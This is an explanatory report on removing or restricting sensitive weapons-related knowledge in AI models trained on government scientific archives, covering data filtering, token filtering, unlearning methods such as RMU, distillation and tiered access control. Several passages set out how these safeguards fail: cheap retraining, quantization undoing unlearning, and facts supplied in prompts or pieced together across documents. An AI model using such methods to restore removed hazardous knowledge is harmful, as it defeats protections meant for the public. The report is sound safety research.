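A filter is more likely to let a fact through if many documents state it. If 20 documents state the same fact and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A model may not learn a fact from one mention, but larger models tend to need fewer mentions than smaller ones.

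### Why an archive is harder than the web

The case in the last row of the table is closer to a scientific archive. Most web pages have nothing to do with biology or metallurgy, so a word list is enough to quickly identify them as harmless. In an archive of laboratory reports, the harmless papers use the same terms as the sensitive ones and often have the same authors.

With the classifier set to a 50% threshold, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 0.94% of general web documents but 2.02% of a later training mixture with more scientific papers, even though half of that mixture was still web text. In tests that included many biology papers, the word list caught about 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. More than a third of the documents in those tests were sensitive, so the list was only a little more precise than flagging everything.

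Old records create further problems for filtering. A word list will miss terms that scanning software has misread and materials that a laboratory called by a project code. A filter that removes whole documents could delete a 300-page report because of one paragraph.

Anthropic had no labelled examples when it built a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful and harmless documents to test their classifiers on. A large model with written instructions did best in those tests. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model answered dangerous questions slightly better than one trained without any filter. They suspected this was because real documents differ too much from the invented ones.

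The government has real examples of nuclear secrets, but they are classified. A classifier trained on them might need protection too, since its scores would show which public passages resemble secrets. Publishing a word list would have a similar effect to publishing the bibliography of the Livermore bomb-design experiment, which the government still withholds. The NNSA has shown that a compromise is possible by giving Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons. A filter for an open archive might start from a similar list.

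### What filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on WMDP, a public benchmark of proxy knowledge about weapons. They first had to fix the biology part, because anyone could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped 405 items that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question.

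| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, plus classifier in the final stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (average) | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filtered models scored about that on the harder test, in which a model cannot compare the answers. They did better than guessing on the test that shows all four answers together, perhaps because some of the wrong answers were easy to rule out. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

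Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's study. Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing again scores 25%. Filtering therefore cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in mathematics, programming, prose or harmless science at that setting. Stricter settings mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

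A model that scores only 8.7 points above guessing has little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models. The test also could not show whether the model had lost any nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's filter covered nuclear and radiological text, but WMDP's questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. While working on GPT-2, Radford had seen that a language model could learn some French from English pages that happened to quote a few French sentences. A filter that removes whole documents must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of English with them.

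The experiment aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier scored each token in context. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

Rathi and Radford trained filtered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to perform equally badly on medical text. For the largest model trained with placeholders, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power they had used. When whole documents were filtered out instead, it would need about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size under both methods, which is encouraging because the models that matter are far bigger.

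Scores on two medical exams fell to about the level of guessing. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not change.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions without knowing the medical material, although some researchers have worried that a model must know dangerous material to recognise and refuse it. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Apparently it only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

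But the method depends on good labels. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it made the models somewhat worse at everything. The researchers also warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

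Token filtering would suit the invented accident summary, which mentions the building and the alloy in one passing sentence. The developer could hide that sentence and keep the safety lessons. But somebody would have to know that the sentence mattered, and a classifier that looks for weapon-related language would be unlikely to flag it.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue training it on whatever the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models twice through 24,453 papers about the proxy topics. The models resisted learning the omitted material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text also didn't teach them the omitted material, though it quickly undid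 the effect of an unlearning method. This matters for a science model because many laboratories will adapt it to their own work for purposes unrelated to weapons.

The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a later study of protein models estimated that one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create. That argument is fair for someone who has to collect and label the material from scratch, but weaker for an open government archive, where the reports missing from the training data may be free to download.

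In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make retraining harder. They also used medicine as the subject to remove, in models of up to 1.03 billion weights. They first filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make a sample of the removed text less likely.

They then retrained each model on medical articles until it could predict unseen ones as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest models, Glarou and Jaggi report:

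| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 0.59 |

The advantage of suppression rose with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Suppression only slightly reduced general ability. Compared with an unfiltered model (last column), it harmed biology performance less than token filtering or unlearning did, but more than document filtering alone.

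At the average length of the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, document filtering lasted for about 16 papers and suppression for about 335, which is roughly twenty times as many but still a small number. Every method eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had seen in pretraining.

O'Brien's models resisted for 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's gave way after two million or fewer, but the tests were different. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical articles. A model probably picks up the vocabulary and style of such articles well before it learns much medicine. After much longer retraining, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone, although by then they were no better protected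 than the token-filtered ones.

Suppression also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless paper, ordinary filtering only leaves that paper out of training, but including it in the suppression sample trains the model to be bad at legitimate science.

### Models trained on sequences

Developers of biological sequence models already use filtering as their main safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and found that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins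 but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

Sequences are simpler to filter than text in one respect, because public databases label most of them with the organism they came from. A developer can remove a group by name and then search for close relatives, without judging what a paragraph means.

Neither case showed how long the protection would last. Other researchers had retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its abilities, but there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with and without filtering, using the design of an older protein model, ESM-2. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They tested several filters, from one that removed only proteins of human-infecting viruses to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

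From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins in the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, the gains were nearly the same, at 0.232 in the unfiltered models and 0.231 in the filtered ones. Most of the difference for viral proteins came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best, so the average overstates the effect of filtering on many of the other families.

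Retraining on the missing sequences undid nearly all of the filtering's effect. The largest model was the most expensive to retrain, taking 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and costing $47 to $79. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, but most of them are public. The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

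Maiwald and colleagues also trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predictions for viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. The model therefore regained part of the missing ability from data that the filter allowed, without any viral sequences. The Energy Department and other agencies hold many measurements of this sort, and a filter that screens only for dangerous organisms would not remove them.

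When the researchers removed the sequences of only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mostly at those families and did not seem able to make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. This suggests that an agency could gain some protection by withholding particular unpublished sequences, although the study measured prediction and not whether a person could do harm.

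### Moonshot's filtered model

Most developers disclose little about how they filter, but the Chinese company Moonshot published a before-and-after figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot describes the model as its most capable open-weight model in the class of about 3 trillion weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

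The new training had thus raised the score by 57.5 points, and removing the attack material lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. The rest presumably came from general improvement in programming and problem-solving. Finding a weakness in software requires much the same understanding as fixing one, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it was selling to programmers.

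The case is less informative about filtering a whole pretraining corpus. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training, so whatever the base had already learned about hacking was still there. Maier also notes that the figures come from a launch announcement, not a technical report. Still, a developer that adds a filter after the base model has been trained on most of the open web should expect a similar result. The same would apply to Genesis-Science-1 if Arcee AI filtered only the material from the national laboratories.

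### Facts that reach the model another way

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about the proxy topics. Their filtered models answered badly from memory but well when the prompt contained the right abstract. An unlearning method helped because it made the models worse at using an abstract in the prompt. But none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages.

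They add that the model may not give much extra help, because a person who can find the passage with a search tool could read it themselves. This is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question, but less convincing for the alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary. Each of those documents is easy to find, and an agent would help by connecting them.

A model can also use out-of-context reasoning to infer a missing fact from the documents the filter leaves in, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. A filter that scores each document separately can miss secrets that are revealed only by combining documents, just as a declassification reviewer can when reading them separately. In the xor example, even a perfect classifier would pass both A and B. A developer could remove every document that bears on the secret, but only if somebody has already thought of the connection.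 Doing so for an archive could mean removing much of the literature on ordinary alloys and furnaces.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The Kimi result suggests a similar limit for skills that come from general ability. If the same holds for nuclear records, a filter could keep out a measurement from one classified experiment but would do much less to keep out a design principle that follows from ordinary physics.

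### Where a filter helps most

Filtering works best on records that entered the corpus by mistake and that few people have copied, which may describe some of the pages that the Energy Department's auditors found. If a filter removes such a page, the model does not memorise it, and someone who wants to train the knowledge back in cannot easily get the text. If a report has been on a public website for 20 years, filtering it out still stops a casual user from getting its contents with a simple question, but does little against a determined user, who can download the report.

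Filtering takes little computing but can remove a lot of scientific knowledge. Losing 9,990 harmless documents from a million hardly matters if they are random web pages, but it matters much more if they are most of what the archive has on how one class of materials behaves under radiation. The tests in these experiments might not reveal such a loss, because they measure school and university subjects, not the specialised knowledge laboratories want from a model. A developer could have materials scientists and nuclear engineers write questions from a sample of the removed documents and see how much worse the filtered model does on them.

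Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer would not need to train both models from scratch, because it could train a copy of the filtered model on the missing material with fairly little compute. Filtering is much less useful after training, because a developer who then finds a sensitive report in the corpus must either repeat part of the training without it or try to remove the knowledge from the finished weights.

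## Can knowledge be removed from a model after training?

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, such as the contents of a report that a filter missed. It can lower a model's score on a dangerous subject almost to the level of guessing, and it costs far less than training the model again. But a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge has left the weights. Unlearning is also harder for secret subjects, because someone must first write down what the model should forget.

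### Two sets of text

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set represents the knowledge that it should keep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general objective, which most methods share. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

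average of ℓ_forget(x; θ) over the forget set + average of ℓ_retain(x; θ) over the retain set

The first loss shrinks as the model gets worse at a text from the forget set, and the second grows if it gets worse at a text from the retain set.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set to increase the model's prediction error there. That error has no upper limit, so the first term keeps rewarding further damage. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reversed training also disrupts unrelated knowledge, which is why developers add the retain term.

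### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on the inside of the model instead of its answers. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from that list. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads forget texts and its usual ones when it reads anything else. The two losses are:

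L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

h_old(t) is the original model's activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h_new(t) is the same activation in the model being trained. The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far along u the activations should go. α is the weight on the retain loss.

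Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and c·u was the point (20, 15). A forget token whose activation starts at (1, −2) adds 19² + 17² = 650 to the forget loss. Training lowers this loss by moving the activation towards (20, 15), where the later layers can't use it. A retain token whose activation starts at (3, 1) adds nothing to the retain loss until the activation moves. If it drifts to (3, 2), it adds 1, and training moves it back towards (3, 1).

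Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set for biology and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for cybersecurity. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

They tested the result on WMDP, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues later used for their filtered models. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to the published abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Random guessing would score 25%.

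| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, lowering general knowledge scores by 7 to 17 points while still leaving the biology score at 44% or more. RMU remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer method with RMU and reports that the newer method led to lower scores on dangerous biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher scores on general knowledge.

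RMU preserved knowledge of college biology and computer science, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, a loss that would matter to a laboratory and that the averages don't show. The Wikipedia articles used as the retain set did little to indicate which related knowledge to keep. A more closely related retain set might have helped, but Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different, because similar texts could teach the forgotten knowledge again. That separation may be hard to achieve in a government archive, where sensitive and harmless reports are often about the same alloys.

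Li and colleagues also doubted how thoroughly RMU removes knowledge. It changes only three layers, so they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had in mind mainly companies that keep their weights private, which can apply RMU just before offering a model to users. They thought it could also remove hazardous knowledge from a model before its developer publishes the weights, as Arcee AI plans to do with Genesis-Science-1, but acknowledged that this does not address the risk of someone training the knowledge back in.

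### How well removal has lasted

Researchers have often recovered knowledge that an unlearning method appeared to have removed, as both Barez and colleagues and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) report.

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records. They are much more doubtful about using it to remove an ability, because an ability draws on many pieces of knowledge and a model may rebuild it from the harmless ones that remain, which is another example of the mosaic effect.

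They also warn that a model that has lost its knowledge of a hazard may fail to recognise it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, but a whole unfamiliar subject is easier to detect than one missing fact.

Repeated unlearning is a problem for anyone who manages an archive, because each round starts from a model that the previous round has already damaged. The Energy Department reported on its search for misreleased nuclear information more than twenty times over several years. A single round of RMU lowered general-knowledge scores by one or two points, so twenty rounds would lower them by 20 to 40 points if the losses simply added up. Nobody knows whether they would, but a developer would do well to collect several requests and handle them together.

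Compressing a model can undo unlearning even when nobody intends it to. Developers often compress a finished model to 4 bits, storing each weight as one of only 16 values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested how this affects unlearning. In the model it studied most closely, the smallest gap between neighbouring values was about 0.00084, but the paper calculated that unlearning spread across the whole model could change a typical weight by only about 0.000002. Rounding to the nearest stored value would usually erase a change that small.

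The table gives Sadhu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology. NPO and SimNPO train a model to treat the forget set's answers as undesirable, and LUNAR redirects the model's activations. MANSU is the remedy they propose.

| Method | Dangerous biology | The same, after compression | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
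| Gradient ascent, three layers only | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Some of the forgotten knowledge returned with three of the methods. Gradient ascent lost five points of forgetting, and changes of two or three points could be due to chance. On cybersecurity questions with a different model, SimNPO lost 13 points. These reversals are far from complete, although the rounding argument seems to predict a complete one. A small share of weights may lie close enough to a rounding boundary for even a tiny change to push them over it. Sadhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found recovery of up to 83%, so the size of the effect depends on the method and the test.

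The table also shows that the two methods with the lowest biology scores ruined the model. Gradient ascent left its general knowledge score slightly below chance.

MANSU first identifies the parts of the model that contribute most to its answers on the forget set, about 3% of the weights. It changes only those parts, and avoids weights that the retain set depends on heavily. Finally, it enlarges every change that is too small to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the biology score a little further in every test. But the forgetting was only partial. The compressed Llama model still scored 39%, and the score of a second model, Qwen-3-8B, fell from 80.3% to 58.1%, less than half of the way to the score expected from guessing. Llama's accuracy on the WMDP questions that MANSU was meant to preserve also fell, from 76.3% to 52.3%.

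### Subjects with harmful and harmless uses

Most tests check whether a model has forgotten one subject and retained others. But a laboratory needs a model that loses the harmful uses of a subject and keeps the harmless ones. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 topics such as cybersecurity and encryption. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of the same topic.

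Kale and Harris first trained ordinary models on both halves of every pair and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. A language model graded the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The overall score, separation, is helpfulness minus harmfulness. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Helpful | Harmful | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
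| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful examples. A model trained to refuse harmful requests also achieved more separation than every unlearning method, at 0.43, though a refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone. The one encouraging trend was in the Qwen family, where RMU's separation rose from 0.26 in a model with 3 billion weights to 0.53 in one with 32 billion.

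Kale and Harris left out catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism, so their benchmark mostly covers subjects like fraud and disinformation. The harmful and harmless answers also came from different language models, so a method could partly separate them by style. A report on how a metal ages in a battery and one on how it ages in a warhead may look much more alike, so they are probably harder to separate.

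### Training a new model on the old one's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result on durability. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

Lee and colleagues started with a small model that had learned equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model until its outputs on both English and Korean text were practically identical to those of the English-only model. Its behaviour suggested that it had unlearned Korean completely, but when they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly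 as the English-only model.

The formerly bilingual model had kept something in its weights that did not show in its outputs, so a new model trained on those outputs could not copy it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a new one, the student. The student was much slower to regain the unwanted skill, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The method also worked for arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction. The results depended on how well the first model had been unlearned. The unlearning method RMU removed multiplication less cleanly than another method did, and its student regained the skill more easily.

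Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and letting distillation repair it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but increased the computing power needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computing power. If retraining a model would cost $50 million, this method would cost $30 to $40 million. The larger saving may be in labelling, because the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires judging all of it.

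Those figures come from very small models, with about 100 million weights in the language test. On WMDP, with a model of 2 billion weights, the removal was again more durable, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, on text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus. Nobody seems to have published a test on a model the size of today's leading ones.

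*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes a different remedy for models made of many sub-networks, called experts. The developer moves the hazardous knowledge into particular experts, then deletes those experts. Both approaches work only if the developer can specify which knowledge to remove.

### The list of what to forget

A forget set works best when it is precise, but a precise forget set on a secret subject is also a guide to the secrets. If it contains only the twelve open reports that matter out of millions, anyone who obtains it does not have to search for them. An official could classify the set by compilation even though every report in it is public.

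Unlearning is even harder for the alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary. Unlearning all three would remove useful knowledge about alloys, furnaces and safety from the model. The developer would rather remove only the conclusion about what the building made, but no document states it. Somebody would have to write it down to put it in the forget set, which would create the document that the state wants nobody to have. If the conclusion concerned weapon design, it would be Restricted Data as soon as it was written.

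Adding harmless texts to a forget set (the texts a model is meant to unlearn) can hide which ones are sensitive, but the model may then lose what it learned from the harmless texts too. If the set has 10 sensitive reports and 990 harmless ones, a random pick has a 1% chance of being sensitive, though a specialist would guess better than that.

A government could instead keep the list inside a secure facility, have cleared staff do the unlearning there, and release only the changed weights. It would have to do this before the model's first release, because anyone with an earlier version could compare the two for hints of what was removed.

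Testing whether the knowledge is gone can also reveal what was secret. A good multiple-choice question names the secret subject and lists the right answer beside three wrong ones. Even without the answer key, the question shows a reader what the government is worried about. Published scores can give clues too, because a sudden fall on one narrow topic suggests that the model had contained sensitive information about it.

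WMDP tests for knowledge adjacent to dangerous knowledge. It excludes every question that a specialist flagged as sensitive, and two more specialists checked each question in biology and chemistry. Its private test consists of 122 of the sensitive biology questions. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, so the public test was a fair stand-in for the private one.

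Officials could do the same for nuclear knowledge, with a public test on neighbouring subjects and a secret one for cleared staff. But the evidence that a public test can stand in for a secret one comes from one small model and one field. It also concerns general knowledge of a field, where someone who knows one thing tends to know others. A single measurement from a classified experiment is different, because a model could lose its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects and still retain that measurement.

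### Forget sets written by a model

Zhu and colleagues tried to build a forget set without experts. Their method needs only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the field into ten parts, lists topics for readers from primary school to doctoral level, and writes 4,000 short textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

A comparison of these machine-written sets with the WMDP specialists' sets covered two models, three unlearning methods and two fields. On a score that gives equal weight to forgetting and to keeping general ability, the specialists' set did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though some differences were small. With RMU and a Mistral model, both sets lowered the biology score from 67.5% to 30.9%. With RMU and a Llama model that started at 71.0%, the specialists' set lowered it to 27.8%, and the machine-written set only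 to 49.2%. The machine-written textbook worked better than passages from the Harry Potter novels for removing knowledge of those novels.

A machine-written forget set is useful for removing a broad and mostly public field. The name of the field reveals nothing, the agency doesn't have to hand over a list of sensitive material, and it could even publish the forget set. The method helps much less with a particular secret. GPT-4o-mini can write only what it knows or can work out, so its textbook would leave out a result that exists only in a restricted archive. If the developer asked the archive-trained model to write the textbook instead, the model might include the result, and the forget set would again be a sensitive document. The method also removes a field rather than a single fact, so the model is likely to get worse at the harmless science in that field.

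### What a low score leaves open

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. On a test with four options per question:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the biology answers before RMU and 8% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8% could include the most dangerous knowledge. Even a score of exactly 25% would not show that all the knowledge was gone. On a test of 1,000 questions, pure guessing will usually score between about 22% and 28%. A model that knew 30 of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 27%, which is within that range.

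A model can also fail a test on something it has kept. The bilingual model in the distillation experiment gave nearly the same outputs as one that had never learned Korean, but it still had a large head start in relearning the language. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), removal may work for one form of a question but not for another with the same meaning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the paper on one of the newest methods, says that passing the current benchmarks doesn't prove that information "can never be recovered", and recommends combining unlearning with careful data selection and access control.

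Knowledge may also be stored outside the model's weights. Unlearning a report achieves little if the model can still look it up in the archive's database. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that also use retrieval, stored memories and other software. They concluded that tests of the model alone cannot establish that knowledge has been removed from the whole system, or that it will not return after later updates.

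Retraining from scratch with the same procedure, but without the documents to be removed, gives a firmer guarantee because those documents have no influence on the new model's weights. Researchers call a removal method "exact" if its results match those of such retraining. Nearly all methods for large models are only approximate.

However, the guarantee covers documents rather than the facts the state is trying to protect. Like a filtered model, the retrained model can still get a fact from other documents or from a prompt. The guarantee also fails if the corpus includes text written by an earlier model trained on F, because that text may contain some of F's content.

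Retraining takes far less compute if the developer saved a copy of the weights before adding the archive, because they only have to repeat the later stage. This gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch, as long as the report was not also in the earlier training data.

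## Who may use a model trained on these records, and how is it secured?

The main alternative to removing knowledge from a model is to treat the model as being as sensitive as its training records and limit who can use it. This leaves the model's scientific knowledge intact, and nobody has to know in advance which documents would reveal a secret when combined. But restricting access protects the model only while its owner controls the weights, and approved users can still combine whatever they are allowed to see.

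The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, already restricts the sharing of models trained on its restricted-access collections of human genomes. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* treats a generative model built from the genomes, including its weights, as a derivative of the data, so an approved researcher who shares the model can break the terms on which they received the data. In 2025 NIH paused the sharing of such models because they may memorise and leak their training data.

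### Open, restricted and classified environments

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, says the Genesis platform is supposed to run in open, restricted and classified environments. In practice, an open environment holds material that anyone may see, a restricted one holds controlled unclassified information, and a classified one runs on isolated networks for people with clearances. The fact sheet says data and models will be secured at each level but doesn't explain how a model would move between levels.

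Moving a model to a more highly classified network is fairly easy. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A commercial model contains no government secrets, so the main worry is whether the software is safe to run.

Moving a model to a lower classification level is much harder than releasing a document. A reviewer can read a report, black out two sentences and know exactly what the public will get. A model with 400 billion weights, the size of the largest one Arcee AI has released, takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nobody can read those weights or black out the sensitive ones, so the reviewer can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

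If testers ask a model 10,000 questions and none of the answers reveals a secret, the true rate of leaks could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because a model that leaked at that rate would pass the test one time in twenty. If the public then asked a million similar questions, up to 300 answers could reveal a secret. A hostile user would get secrets at a higher rate by choosing questions more cleverly than the testers did.

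An agency can instead keep the model in the classified environment and release selected answers, each of which a reviewer can read. This process is slow, and many harmless answers can still combine into a mosaic, as harmless reports can.

Another arrangement keeps the records out of the model altogether. In Lee, in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, Ian Lee of the contractor ShorePoint describes a design that a panel discussed at a 2026 conference for the national laboratories' IT staff. It has three tiers:

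- The Vault holds the data on isolated systems that no AI model can reach.
- The Reference Librarian knows what the Vault contains, checks each user's authority, and passes on only what that user may see.
- The Scholar is the AI model, which reasons about whatever the Librarian supplies.

The audience mostly asked how to prepare the existing archives for the Librarian, which needs an accurate, machine-readable label on every item. Lee reports that decades of classified data have inconsistent, outdated or missing labels. Laboratories also interpret classification guidance differently and have no shared vocabulary for it. Lee's company sells services in this field, but the Energy Department describes the same labeling problem in its own historic nuclear records. Even perfect labels would not solve the mosaic problem, because each label covers only one item.

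### Who can use the American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud is the part of the Genesis platform meant for open science, according to ESnet's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). It connects laboratories that have until now required dozens of separate logins. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to it.

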